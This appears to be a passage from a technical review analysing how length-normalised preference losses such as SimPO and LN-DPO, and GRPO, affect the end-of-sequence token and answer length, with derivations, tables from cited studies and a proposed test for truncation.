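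A dataset's average lengths don't determine whether SimPO pushes, overall, towards or away from stopping. The weights on EOS tokens depend on 1/|y|, so a few very short answers can dominate the average weight. Suppose half of the chosen answers have 10 tokens and half have 190, while every rejected answer has 90. The chosen answers are longer on average, at 100 tokens, but the average weight on their EOS tokens is 0.13, against 0.03 for the rejected ones. SimPO would then push towards stopping even though raters preferred longer answers on average. Length averaging can shorten answers in this way, but the effect doesn't depend on how predictable their endings are. Developers can check for it before training by comparing the mean of 1/|y| for chosen and rejected answers.

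The URSLA conjecture still implies a small bias towards stopping, through the factor s. If longer answers are more predictable per token, a short chosen answer starts with a slightly lower reward than the longer rejected answer, so the pair gets slightly more weight. With Gupta and colleagues' Alpaca figures for 201 and 401 tokens, γ = 0.5 and β = 2.5, s is 0.633 when the chosen answer is the shorter one and 0.612 when it is the longer. In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, those that favour stopping would count about 3% more than those that discourage it.

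### Where the probability taken from rejected tokens goes

The EOS token has a probability at every position in an answer. The probabilities at each position add up to one, so when training makes a rejected answer's next token less likely, the combined probability of the other tokens must rise. If EOS becomes more likely partway through an answer, the model is more likely to stop there, even though no answer in the data ends there. This is the most plausible way for training on fixed pairs to cause early stopping.

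A model computes its probabilities from one raw score, or logit, per token in the vocabulary. If y is the token that the rejected answer contains at some position, a downward push of size ε lowers its logit by ε(1 − p_y) and raises the logit of every other token v by εp_v. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the log-probability of v has changed by approximately

$$\Delta \log p_v \approx \varepsilon\Big(p_v + p_y - \sum_u p_u^2\Big)$$

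where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The token v gains when its own probability and y's together exceed that sum. A distribution with one dominant token has a large sum, so the dominant token gains and nearly everything else loses. The formula treats the logits as free to move separately, whereas real updates change them together through shared parameters, so it describes a tendency and not an exact outcome.

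The table shows it applied, with ε = 1, to three made-up positions in a rejected answer. In the middle of the phrase, one other token has probability 0.90. At the two sentence ends, 20 other tokens each have probability 0.01.

| Position | Probability of recorded token | Probability of EOS | Change in log-probability of recorded token | Change in log-probability of EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a phrase | 0.02 | 0.001 | −1.77 | −0.79 |
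| End of a sentence, answer unfinished | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.40 |
| End of a sentence, answer complete | 0.10 | 0.70 | −1.30 | +0.30 |

Displaced probability reaches EOS mainly where EOS was already likely. In the middle of a phrase, EOS loses probability along with the recorded token. When the answer is complete, the gain is harmless or even useful, because the recorded token was the start of padding. The gain is worrying when the answer is unfinished. In that case, EOS holds half of the probability outside the recorded token but gains about two thirds of what that token loses. Truncation caused this way would fall at sentence ends, where readers would find it harder to notice than an answer that breaks off mid-sentence.

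Chosen answers produce the opposite effect at the same kinds of position. Raising the token that continues a chosen answer takes probability away from EOS. To see which effect wins, suppose that both answers have a sentence end every 20 tokens, that EOS has probability q at each sentence end inside the answer and p_end at the real end, and that the model treats all sentence ends alike. Adding up the pushes on the EOS logit gives, for one pair:

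$$\text{SimPO:}\quad \beta s\,(1 - p_{\text{end}} + q)\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right)$$

$$\text{DPO:}\quad \beta s\,q\,\frac{|y_l| - |y_w|}{20}$$

In SimPO, the pushes from sentence ends within the two answers cancel almost completely, because a longer answer has more sentence ends but gives each one proportionally less weight. The remaining push depends on the reciprocals of the lengths, as before. In DPO, the pushes at the ends of the two answers cancel, and the remaining push depends on the difference in the number of sentence ends. Both remaining pushes are negative when the chosen answer is longer, so both losses discourage stopping in that case.

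This may partly explain how a slight skew in the labels could double the length of DPO's answers. In the dialogues that Park and colleagues used, chosen answers were about four tokens longer than rejected ones. The resulting push against stopping is tiny for a single pair, but on average it has the same sign across the dataset. Lu and colleagues' experiment with pairs whose chosen answer was always shorter is a rough test of the opposite case. Training on those pairs should have taught DPO to stop much too readily, which fits its collapse on IFEval, the test that includes minimum word counts. SamPO, which did not collapse, gives less weight to the EOS tokens of long answers, much as averaging does.

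The cancellation inside the answers fails if training lowers the probability of both the chosen and rejected answers, which a loss based on their difference allows. Meng and colleagues suggest this drop as one explanation for their models' lower scores on school mathematics. They cite earlier work on pairs in which the right and wrong answers differ by one token, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5. When the tokens that continue a chosen answer also become less likely, EOS can become more likely at sentence ends inside both answers.

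*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how each token's log-probability changes over training. It finds that a small set of outlier tokens, whose probability drops very sharply, accounts for a significant part of the total fall in the chosen answers' log-probability. This helps to explain how a model can write better answers while the chosen answers become less likely, since the probability of most of their tokens barely changes.

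When falls in log-probability are concentrated in a few tokens, an averaged loss can also drop without any truncation. If one token in a 100-token rejected answer goes from a log-probability of −0.5 to −10.5, the answer's average falls by 0.1 and its SimPO reward by 0.25. The effect on stopping depends on which token it is. If it is the answer's EOS token, the model becomes very unlikely to stop there and will tend to run on. If it is the first word of a new paragraph, EOS is one of the likelier tokens to replace it, and the model may leave the paragraph out. Counting how many of the tokens with large falls are EOS tokens, and how many come straight after a sentence end, would show which happens more often.

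*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds a term to the loss that keeps the combined length-normalised probability of the two answers from falling. The term works with both DPO and SimPO. With DPO, the likelihood of the chosen answers stayed about the same throughout training, and the term especially reduced the drops among the outlier tokens. The paper reports a relative gain of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and of more than 9% on general benchmarks. These scores don't measure whether the model stops early, but the term should also limit how much probability EOS gains, because less is displaced from the two answers.

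### What happened to the EOS token in trained models

In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured the EOS token's probability directly. They trained models to act as a therapist in Chinese-language dialogues with autistic children, without agreeing when the child gives a wrong answer. Each of their 912 training pairs has a good (chosen) reply and a bad (rejected) one that differ by as few edits as possible. The replies are very short, averaging 16.3 characters for chosen ones and 12.8 for rejected ones.

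They gave each model the dialogue and the full text of a reference reply, then measured the probability that the model would stop there. This probability was substantially lower after DPO than in the fine-tuned starting model. They also let the models generate up to 16 more tokens, always choosing the most likely one. The median probability of the end-of-sequence (EOS) token was lower after DPO at every step, and there were more cases in which the EOS probability never exceeded 0.3. The DPO model's own replies to the 182 test dialogues averaged 17.8 tokens, compared with 9.5 for the starting model. Repeats made up 4.1% of their four-token sequences, up from 1.0%.

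In the one direct measurement of stopping after training on fixed pairs, DPO made the model worse at stopping, not too quick to stop. That direction is expected from the gradient, because the chosen replies are longer. The effect may also be stronger when the model is less certain to stop after rejected replies than after chosen ones. The push on an EOS logit is the token's weight times 1 − p, where p is the probability of EOS at that point. If p is 0.95 at the end of the chosen reply and 0.90 at the end of the rejected one, the pushes are in the ratio of +0.05 to −0.10, so the push against stopping is larger.

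Variants of the method give a more specific test. TD-DPO is DPO with different weights for different tokens. Lai and colleagues identify the tokens that the two replies in a pair share. In the rejected reply only, they halve the weight of those tokens and double the weight of the rest. They also tried the same weights on the chosen reply only and on both replies, as well as a masked version that ignores shared tokens. EOS probably counts as a shared token, because both replies end with it.

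| Training | Weight of shared tokens in chosen reply | Weight of shared tokens in rejected reply | Mean tokens in replies | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 9.54 | 0.98% |
| Masked DPO | 0 | 0 | 9.32 | 0.45% |
| TD-DPO (rejected reply only) | 1 | 0.5 | 7.75 | 0.33% |
| Both replies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.00 | 1.41% |
| Chosen reply only | 0.5 | 1 | 17.16 | 5.28% |
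| DPO | 1 | 1 | 17.76 | 4.13% |

If EOS counts as a shared token, the results are close to what the gradient predicts. With no push on EOS, length hardly changed. Replies became shorter when the upward push in the chosen reply was twice the downward push in the rejected one, and nearly doubled in length when the ratio was reversed. DPO fits less well, because its two pushes are equal but its replies were the longest. Lai and colleagues attribute the differences to unnecessary changes in shared tokens generally, which is compatible with this explanation because EOS would be one of those tokens.

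In the same tests, the SimPO model's replies averaged 7.9 tokens, down from the starting model's 9.5. The gradient account predicts longer replies if the average lengths are a fair guide. They may not be, because among replies this short, a few very short chosen ones could be enough to make the sum of reciprocals favour stopping.

We can't confidently attribute the shortening to averaging. TD-DPO uses weighted sums, yet its replies were slightly shorter than SimPO's. CPO, which compares plain sums, averaged 8.8 tokens. When the pairs were built without the minimal-edit rule, the gap between SimPO and CPO widened, with SimPO at 8.8 tokens and CPO at 11.2. On a separate set of ordinary therapy dialogues, SimPO's replies were about a tenth shorter than the starting model's, but their semantic similarity to the reference replies was almost the same (70.6 against 70.7). Lost content would probably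 have lowered that score. Results from replies of about eight tokens in a single clinical setting are also a poor guide to answers of several hundred tokens.

### A failed prediction about summed scores

Existing experiments can test a similar prediction. In Lemma 5, Gupta and colleagues argue that a loss on summed log-probabilities gives the model an incentive to write short answers. Meng and colleagues' SimPO model wrote long answers instead when trained without length normalisation. Their appendix reports that dividing by length made answers shorter in most cases, by up to 25%. CPO, which compares sums but adds a supervised term, produced answers that were on average 50% longer than SimPO's.

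The lemma is correct about the scores, but it is a mistake to treat length as something that training on stored answers can adjust. Training can change only how much each pair contributes and which tokens it makes more or less likely. When scores are summed over tokens, pairs with short chosen answers start with almost no loss, so nearly all of the learning comes from pairs with long chosen answers. In those pairs, the chosen answer continues past more sentence ends than the rejected one does, so training discourages stopping and leads to long outputs.

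Lemma 6 uses the same inference from the slope of a score to a model's behaviour. The inference's failure for sums doesn't completely refute Lemma 6, because Meng and colleagues tested a pairwise loss on stored answers, whereas Gupta and colleagues also train on sets of new answers that the model generates.

### When the model's answers become the next round's data

The objection that answer length is fixed does not apply to iterative training. In Gupta and colleagues' version, the current model writes five answers to each prompt in one portion of UltraFeedback. A reward model scores them, and the top two become the preferred set and the bottom two the rejected set. After training on these sets, the updated model answers the next portion. The answers are still fixed within a round, so the gradient works as before, but its effects on length can build up across rounds.

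Whether a model learns to stop early from fixed answers depends mainly on the reward model. If the reward model prefers complete answers, truncated ones end up in the rejected set. Length normalisation then discourages truncation, and does so more strongly when the truncated answer is shorter. For example, in a SimPO pair with a truncated 50-token rejected answer and a complete 200-token chosen one, the push against stopping at token 50 has a weight of 0.05, while the push towards stopping at token 200 has a weight of 0.0125. DPO would weight the two equally.

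This correction works only if at least one of the five answers is complete. If each answer is truncated independently with probability 0.2, all five are truncated on only 0.03% of prompts. This rises to 3% at a probability of 0.5 and 33% at 0.8. A mild tendency to stop early should therefore correct itself, but a severe one might not, because the reward model would often have only truncated answers to choose from.

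Averaging is dangerous when combined with a reward model that favours short answers. Suppose chosen answers are always 10% shorter than the average length and rejected ones 10% longer. The net push towards stopping is 0.0025 when answers average 200 tokens, 0.005 at 100 and 0.01 at 50. This push doubles each time the length halves, so answers shrink faster as they get shorter. A reward model that favours long answers has less and less effect on stopping as answers grow, so lengthening slows down. A reward model could realistically favour short answers. Fein and colleagues found several recent reward models that marked correct answers down for padding, although a model that penalises padding may still penalise missing content.

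We can't tell from Meng and colleagues' results whether this happens with SimPO, because they sampled answers only once, before training. Gupta and colleagues ran three rounds with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The LC win rate rose from 37.4% after the first round to 52.2% after the third, and the raw win rate from 38.7% to 60.3%. The gap between them grew from 1.3 points to 8.1, and on Mistral-7B-Instruct it grew from 1.2 to 6.0. A raw win rate well above the LC one usually means that a model's answers are longer than the baseline's, so answers in these runs probably became longer over the rounds. But their loss penalised early EOS tokens, which may have prevented a collapse towards short answers. Running plain SimPO for several rounds, and recording the average length and the probability of EOS at sentence ends after each, would show whether answers become shorter without the penalty.

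## Do models trained this way answer too briefly?

Most of the models that Meng and colleagues trained with an averaged loss wrote longer answers than before preference training. On AlpacaEval 2, where they appear to measure length in characters, SimPO raised Gemma-2-9B-it's average answer length by 17%, from 1,571 to 1,833. It shortened Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers from 1,899 to 1,825, but DPO, which doesn't divide by length, shortened them almost as much, to 1,837.

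### Lengths by method

An appendix to the SimPO paper gives average response lengths on AlpacaEval 2 for a wider set of methods. Its figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct differ slightly from those above, but the order is the same.

| Method | Divides by length | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 914 | 1,676 | 1,082 | 1,920 |
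| DPO | No | 1,477 | 1,808 | 1,585 | 1,883 |
| R-DPO | No | 1,335 | 1,784 | 1,529 | 1,854 |
| SLiC-HF | No | 1,525 | 2,088 | 1,540 | 1,977 |
| CPO | No | 1,827 | 3,245 | 2,495 | 2,166 |
| RRHF | Yes | 1,630 | 1,927 | 1,186 | 1,805 |
| ORPO | Yes | 1,475 | 2,022 | 1,628 | 1,888 |
| SimPO | Yes | 1,868 | 2,193 | 1,795 | 1,825 |

The three averaged losses, RRHF, ORPO and SimPO, all gave longer answers than the starting model in three of the four settings. SimPO doubled answer length on Mistral-7B Base, and its answers in those three settings were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all three losses shortened answers by 2% to 6%, but so did DPO and R-DPO.

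The results on Arena-Hard's technical questions are similar. SimPO lengthened answers by 34%, 11% and 61% in the first three settings and shortened them by 15% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where DPO shortened them by 11%. SimPO also raised that model's win rate from 22.3% to 33.8%. The benchmark doesn't correct for length, so answers that had lost necessary steps would probably have done worse.

These comparisons show what preference training as a whole did to length, and the labels and the starting model also affect that. To isolate the division by length, Meng and colleagues measured the two Mistral models trained with and without it:

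| Model and benchmark | SimPO | SimPO without normalisation | Effect of dividing by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 1,868 | 2,345 | 20% shorter |
| Base, Arena-Hard | 699 | 851 | 18% shorter |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 2,193 | 2,067 | 6% longer |
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 539 | 679 | 21% shorter |

Dividing log-probabilities by length tends to produce shorter answers than summing them, but the normalised models still wrote longer answers than their starting models. The unnormalised models tended to repeat themselves and scored worse, so the shorter answers seem to come from less repetition, though average lengths could hide some truncated answers.

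In one later experiment, the averaged losses produced shorter answers than most of the others. Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to relabel answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then retrained the model with every method. Its answers averaged 1,920 characters before this training. Afterwards, they averaged 1,700 with RRHF, 1,777 with SimPO and 1,803 with ORPO, the three averaged losses, but 2,000 with DPO, 1,933 with R-DPO and 2,086 with CPO. SimPO and DPO had the same raw win rate, 47.5%, although SimPO's answers were 11% shorter. All three averaged losses also beat the starting model's raw win rate of 25.3%, so if they caused any truncation, it lowered the win rate by less than the other effects of training raised it.

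When Meng and colleagues asked what language people speak in Argentina, the SimPO version of Llama-3-8B Base replied in one sentence that it is Spanish, and compared the Argentine variety with those of neighbouring countries. The SimPO version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct went on to describe its grammar, slang and pronunciation. Meng and colleagues prefer the longer reply for its detail, but the short one answers the question. Both models were trained with SimPO, so the difference in length comes largely from the models they were trained from.

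### The study that introduced LN-DPO

Ahrabian and colleagues saw answers shorten more clearly when they trained Phi-3 Medium with many combinations of settings for DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO. The preference pairs came from SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety and helpfulness, and the test prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the answers.

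The table gives the best run of each method. The changes are relative to DPO's value, so "3.1% higher" than 77.1% means 79.5%.

| Measure | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 119.8 tokens | 15.9% shorter | 22.9% shorter |
| Mean reward score | 1.6 | 0.3% higher | 2.7% higher |
| Answers that outscore the dataset's chosen answer | 77.1% | 0.8% higher | 3.1% higher |
| Answers that outscore the starting model's | 60.7% | 2.1% higher | 5.0% higher |

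LN-DPO's answers averaged about 101 tokens and SimPO's about 92, with no loss of reward. If the shorter answers had left out necessary content, their scores should have fallen, provided the reward model penalises omissions. However, an average can hide a small share of badly truncated answers. Safety prompts are also an easy test for short answers, because a brief refusal is often complete.

SimPO's small lead in reward may be partly luck, because the best of many runs tends to score higher than the best of a few. Ahrabian and colleagues tried 24 combinations of SimPO's two settings, β and γ, but only six values of β for LN-DPO and five for DPO.

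The experiment also limited every answer to 256 tokens. If DPO produced more long answers than the other methods, the limit cut more of them off, and the real difference in length is larger than the table shows.

The shortening was clear in the best 1% of runs but began to fade as Ahrabian and colleagues included worse ones. Among the best 25%, LN-DPO even had a higher share of very long answers than DPO. This fits poorly with the idea that dividing by length always makes models answer more briefly.

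Several differences between the two studies could explain why SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's here but usually longer in Meng and colleagues' tests. Ahrabian and colleagues searched over learning rates up to 20 times the highest that Meng and colleagues tried, and over runs of up to three epochs, whereas Meng and colleagues settled on one. Park and colleagues had found that DPO's answers keep getting longer as training continues, so training the DPO model more heavily would make SimPO's answers look short by comparison.

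The training pairs probably matter more. Meng and colleagues report that the pairs for Mistral-7B Base strongly favoured long answers, whereas the chosen and rejected answers for Mistral-7B-Instruct had similar lengths. When they added length normalisation to DPO, the LC win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% on the Base model but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% on the Instruct model. The effect of length normalisation evidently depends on the data. If the SafeRLHF pairs include many very short chosen answers, such as refusals, the 1/|y| weights in the gradient would push the model towards stopping.

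### The answers that Gupta and colleagues printed

Gupta and colleagues plotted the distribution of answer lengths for SimPO, InfoNCA and their own method, REFA. InfoNCA trains on several scored answers per prompt and uses a reference model. They describe REFA's lengths as more balanced than InfoNCA's potentially verbose answers and SimPO's terse ones. REFA's loss penalises early end-of-sequence tokens, so models trained with it should write longer answers than SimPO models, whether or not SimPO causes truncation. The plot shows only length, so it can't be used to identify incomplete answers.

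They also print two pairs of answers in full. The first prompt asks whether the model is as capable as ChatGPT. SimPO's reply has about 90 words and REFA's about 115. Both say no, then describe ChatGPT's abilities and the model's own. REFA's reply ends with an extra sentence praising ChatGPT.

In the second pair, a user asks for an email inviting friends to dinner on Friday. SimPO's version has about 205 words, with spaces for the date, time and address, a request to reply by a certain day, a question about dietary needs and a signature. REFA's has about 285 words and no space for the address. It runs past its natural end, with more text after "Warm regards", a second sign-off of "Best regards" and then a suggestion to add an emoji. SimPO's email is, if anything, more complete despite being shorter.

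Two examples are too few to show how often either model stops too soon. But Gupta and colleagues chose them for a paper in which they attribute premature truncation to methods like SimPO, and neither example shows it. The three studies mainly use length, reward and win rate to evaluate their models, and none of these measures how often a model leaves an answer unfinished.

### School mathematics as an indirect test

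If an answer to a mathematics problem stops before giving the result, it scores zero, so accuracy gives some information about truncation. Meng and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 28.13% | 21.76% | 42.15% | 22.21% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40.49% | 40.33% | 36.85% | 35.25% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 46.32% | 38.67% | 50.04% | 31.54% |
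| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.69% | 49.81% | 64.59% | 50.72% |

SimPO lowered accuracy in every setting, by up to 18 points. It did 5 points worse than DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 7 points worse on Llama-3-8B Base, and answers ending too early could explain those gaps. But on the other two models, DPO, which does not normalise for length, lost about as much accuracy as SimPO. ORPO, which does normalise for length, improved accuracy on both Base models, though its supervised term may have prevented a loss, as Meng and colleagues suggest.

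Meng and colleagues' test of the learning rate gives a better explanation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 78.5% on a separate zero-shot version of GSM8K before training. After SimPO, it scored 77.0% with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ but only 57.4% with twice that rate. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by nearly 7 points at the higher rate and hardly changed at the lower one. They call this catastrophic forgetting, in which further training erases earlier abilities. Answers that end too soon could contribute to the lower scores, but dividing by length doesn't cause the drop on its own, because both runs did it.

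Gemma-2-9B-it lost nothing. It scored 87.4% before training and 88.0% after SimPO, compared with 88.5% after DPO.

### Shortening chains of thought

Reasoning models write a long chain of steps before they answer, and developers often want to shorten that chain. They can check accuracy to see whether they have shortened it too much. When researchers made Qwen3-8B skip its reasoning on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, its accuracy dropped from 62.1% to 25.8%.

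*SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss with SimPO's formula to shorten reasoning. The method is meant to fix "under-thinking", their term for dropping a promising idea for another too soon, not for ending the answer too soon. It splits a chain of thought wherever the model changes direction, which it detects from phrases such as "alternatively" or from a jump in the model's uncertainty at the boundary between two steps.

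The model then continues from each idea while the sampling procedure suppresses words such as "wait" and "but". If the new continuation reaches the correct answer, it becomes the chosen text, and the original continuation, which changes direction, becomes the rejected text. Training applies SimPO's loss to this pair, given the question and the shared idea.

Peng and colleagues also trained models with DPO on the same pairs, with plain supervised fine-tuning on the chosen continuations, and with SimPO's ordinary form, which compares whole chains of thought. Each cell gives accuracy, then the mean token count.

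| Training | 1.5B model, MATH-500 | 1.5B model, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0%, 4,385 | 27.5%, 11,273 | 91.4%, 4,724 | 62.1%, 10,895 |
| Supervised, on continuations | 78.0%, 2,661 | 20.8%, 6,650 | 91.4%, 3,020 | 60.8%, 8,663 |
| DPO, on continuations | 82.8%, 4,428 | 26.7%, 11,364 | 92.8%, 4,594 | 60.0%, 10,628 |
| SimPO, on whole chains | 81.6%, 4,049 | 29.2%, 10,592 | 93.6%, 2,908 | 60.8%, 9,151 |
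| SteadyThought | 83.6%, 2,691 | 30.8%, 7,577 | 93.4%, 2,139 | 64.6%, 7,640 |

With SteadyThought, chains of thought became 30% to 55% shorter and accuracy didn't fall. The gains in accuracy are too small to be certain, because AIME has only 30 problems. Peng and colleagues ran them eight times, so the rise from 62.1% to 64.6% amounts to six answers out of 240. A large loss from early stopping would still have been visible. Supervised fine-tuning illustrates such a loss, as it shortened the smaller model's chains about as much as SteadyThought did but lowered its accuracy on both tests.

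DPO used the same pairs as SteadyThought but barely changed the length of the chains. The chosen continuations were usually much shorter than the rejected ones, and Peng and colleagues think this difference interfered with DPO's learning. It could have done so by letting the loss fall too easily. Suppose the rejected text has 5,000 tokens and β is 0.1. Lowering each token's log-probability by just 0.01 creates a margin of 5 and reduces the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.007, after which the pair has almost no further effect. An averaged loss requires a much larger change per token. Together with the extra weight on the EOS token of a short chosen answer, this could explain why SteadyThought shortened reasoning so much more. But SteadyThought also drops the reference model and adds a target margin, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

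In another experiment, which comes closer to testing for the shortcut, Peng and colleagues collected chains of thought whose first idea was wrong and had each model continue from there. After SteadyThought training, both models wrote continuations about 30% shorter and recovered from the wrong start more often, with accuracy rising from 13.2% to 20.3% on the smaller model and from 23.5% to 26.6% on Qwen3-8B.

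Most continuations still failed, however, and it is unclear from the average whether the models spent fewer tokens on the failures in particular. A model could improve on problems it can rescue and give up sooner on the rest. But chains of thought also became shorter on problems that a model solved both before and after training, so giving up sooner can't explain the whole reduction.

This evidence applies to carefully filtered data, in which every chosen continuation had reached a correct result, so the pairs consistently rewarded finishing. Pairs of general chat answers may not do so. Whether solutions become longer or shorter also depends on the pairs. The LN-DPO model of Prignano and colleagues, which learned from solutions written by a much larger model, wrote longer solutions after training.

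### When models use different EOS tokens

Even a clear change in length may be unrelated to averaging. Many models have more than one EOS token, typically one for the end of a document and another for the end of a chat turn. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) show that a mismatch between them can ruin a model's ability to stop.

One study examined on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores each token. Training raises a token's probability if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and lowers it otherwise. The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, normally ended its answers with the end-of-document token. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, favoured the end-of-turn token, to which the student gave a probability of only about 10⁻¹¹.

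Suppose an answer is complete and the student stops with its usual EOS token, which it gives a probability of 0.8. The teacher is also likely to stop, but it gives that token a probability of 0.01 and the other EOS token 0.9. The training signal is log 0.01 − log 0.8, or −4.4, which strongly discourages the student from stopping. If the two tokens counted as one, the signal would be log 0.91 − log 0.8, or +0.13, which slightly encourages it to stop.

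In the real experiment, the student's probability for its usual EOS token fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero. Many answers ran on until they reached the limit of 7,168 tokens, often repeating themselves after giving the correct result. Letting either token end an answer during sampling did not help, because the student almost never produced the teacher's token. Adding the two tokens' probabilities in the loss largely solved the problem, and it also worked on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. It may not always be enough, because in a run with another model, K2-Horizon, answers grew longer again late in training even though the student had adopted the teacher's EOS token.

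The mismatch made answers too long, and distillation uses a different loss from SimPO or LN-DPO. But a similar fault could affect preference training if the code ended stored answers with one EOS token while the model normally used another. The loss would then act mainly on a token that rarely ends the model's answers, and the measured lengths would be weak evidence about the effect of normalisation. Checking the configuration files can't rule this out, because the two Gemma models that Yang and colleagues tested list the same EOS tokens but normally end their answers with different ones.

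### How to test for truncation

A convincing test would start by training the same model on the same preference pairs with DPO and with LN-DPO, tuning β separately for each. It would also compare SimPO with and without normalisation, since the shortcut should be stronger without a reference model. Researchers would repeat each run with several random seeds and measure how often the model's answers were incomplete before preference training.

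The prompts should make completeness easy to judge, for example by asking for five numbered steps or a comparison on three named points. Raters who don't know which model wrote an answer would then mark whether each part is present, separately from how good it is. Judge models could do most of the marking, since those that Soumik tested nearly always preferred complete answers to cut ones. Researchers should first check the judges on two harder kinds of answer: those cut at the end of a sentence, which should fail, and short but complete ones, which should pass.

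About 600 answers per model would be enough to detect a rise in unfinished answers from 2% to 5%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. The 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2 would therefore be enough, though many have no fixed list of parts to check. The token limit must be generous, and researchers should record whether each answer ended with an EOS token or at the limit.

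The probability of stopping is a more sensitive measure than finished text. Researchers would feed every model the same complete answers and record the total probability of all its EOS tokens at each sentence end before the last. Small changes accumulate. With ten such points, a model with a 1% chance of stopping at each reaches the end of the answer 90% of the time, but a model with a 3% chance does so only 74% of the time. Researchers should measure good and poor answers separately, because Gupta and colleagues claim that models learn to cut poor answers short in particular.

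Researchers could block the end-of-sequence token at the point where a model stops and let it write another hundred tokens. If the extra text often supplies a missing step or a correct result, the model was stopping too soon.

| Measurement | Result if training truncates answers | Result if training removes padding |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | Falls | Falls |
| Share of answers with every requested part | Falls | Stays about the same |
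| Probability of stopping before the content is complete | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Completeness after forced continuation | Rises | Stays about the same |

Truncation could be attributed to dividing by length only if it appeared in the normalised runs and not in their unnormalised counterparts. If it appeared in both, the more likely cause would be the preference pairs or the way the training code handles EOS tokens.

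## Why dividing by length can also lengthen wrong answers

In research on problems with checkable answers, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by length in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, makes wrong answers longer. This is compatible with the claim that dividing by length teaches models to cut bad answers short, because developers divide a different quantity in each case.

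### How GRPO uses length

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a numerical result. DeepSeek used it to train the reasoning model R1-Zero. The model writes a group of G answers to each problem, and the program gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. An answer's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

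$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Correct answers have positive advantages and wrong ones negative. Every token in an answer shares its advantage, and GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over the group. At the first step after the model has written the answers, the update is:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t})$$

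Suppose a group contains one correct and one wrong answer at each of two lengths, 100 and 1,000 tokens. Correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong answers have an advantage of −1. The last two columns show the effect of averaging over all 2,200 tokens in the group instead.

| Answer | GRPO: push per token | GRPO: push on whole answer | Token average: push per token | Token average: push on whole answer |
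|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.0025 | +0.25 | +0.00045 | +0.045 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.00025 | +0.25 | +0.00045 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0025 | −0.25 | −0.00045 | −0.045 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.00025 | −0.25 | −0.00045 | −0.45 |

Suppose one wrong answer is ten times as long as another. Under GRPO, both get the same total penalty, but the long one spreads it over ten times as many tokens. Training therefore discourages each token of the short answer ten times as strongly, including the EOS token that ended it. If both answers are correct, training instead encourages each token of the short one ten times as strongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours short correct answers and long wrong ones.

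The standard policy-gradient formula leads to the same conclusion. To raise the expected value of a reward, training should weight the gradient of each sampled answer's log-probability by that reward. GRPO weights it by A/|y|, so the effective reward for that step is the advantage divided by length. In the example, this is −0.01 for the short wrong answer and −0.001 for the long one. Lengthening a wrong answer from 100 to 1,000 tokens therefore raises the effective reward by 0.009, whereas correcting a wrong 1,000-token answer without changing its length raises it by only 0.002.

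The division's effect on average length is less clear, because it favours shorter correct answers but longer wrong ones. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so correct and wrong answers have equal total weight even if only a few are correct. With four correct answers out of 16, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, for totals of +6.9 and −6.9. The argument therefore supports a growing length gap between wrong and correct answers more strongly than an increase in average length.

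### Removing the division: Dr. GRPO

Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), the corrected method from Liu, Chen and colleagues, removes the division by length and by the standard deviation of the rewards. Their code divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the answer's length. Each token in the two wrong answers then gets the same penalty.

When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on competition mathematics problems with GRPO and Dr. GRPO, its answers grew longer at first in both runs. With GRPO they kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed, while with Dr. GRPO they levelled off. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were substantially shorter, without a drop in accuracy. GRPO also inflated answer length in a comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

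The experiment supports the argument but doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation. That change gives less weight to problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, which could affect length too. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also notes the drawback that the gradients vary more from one batch to the next.

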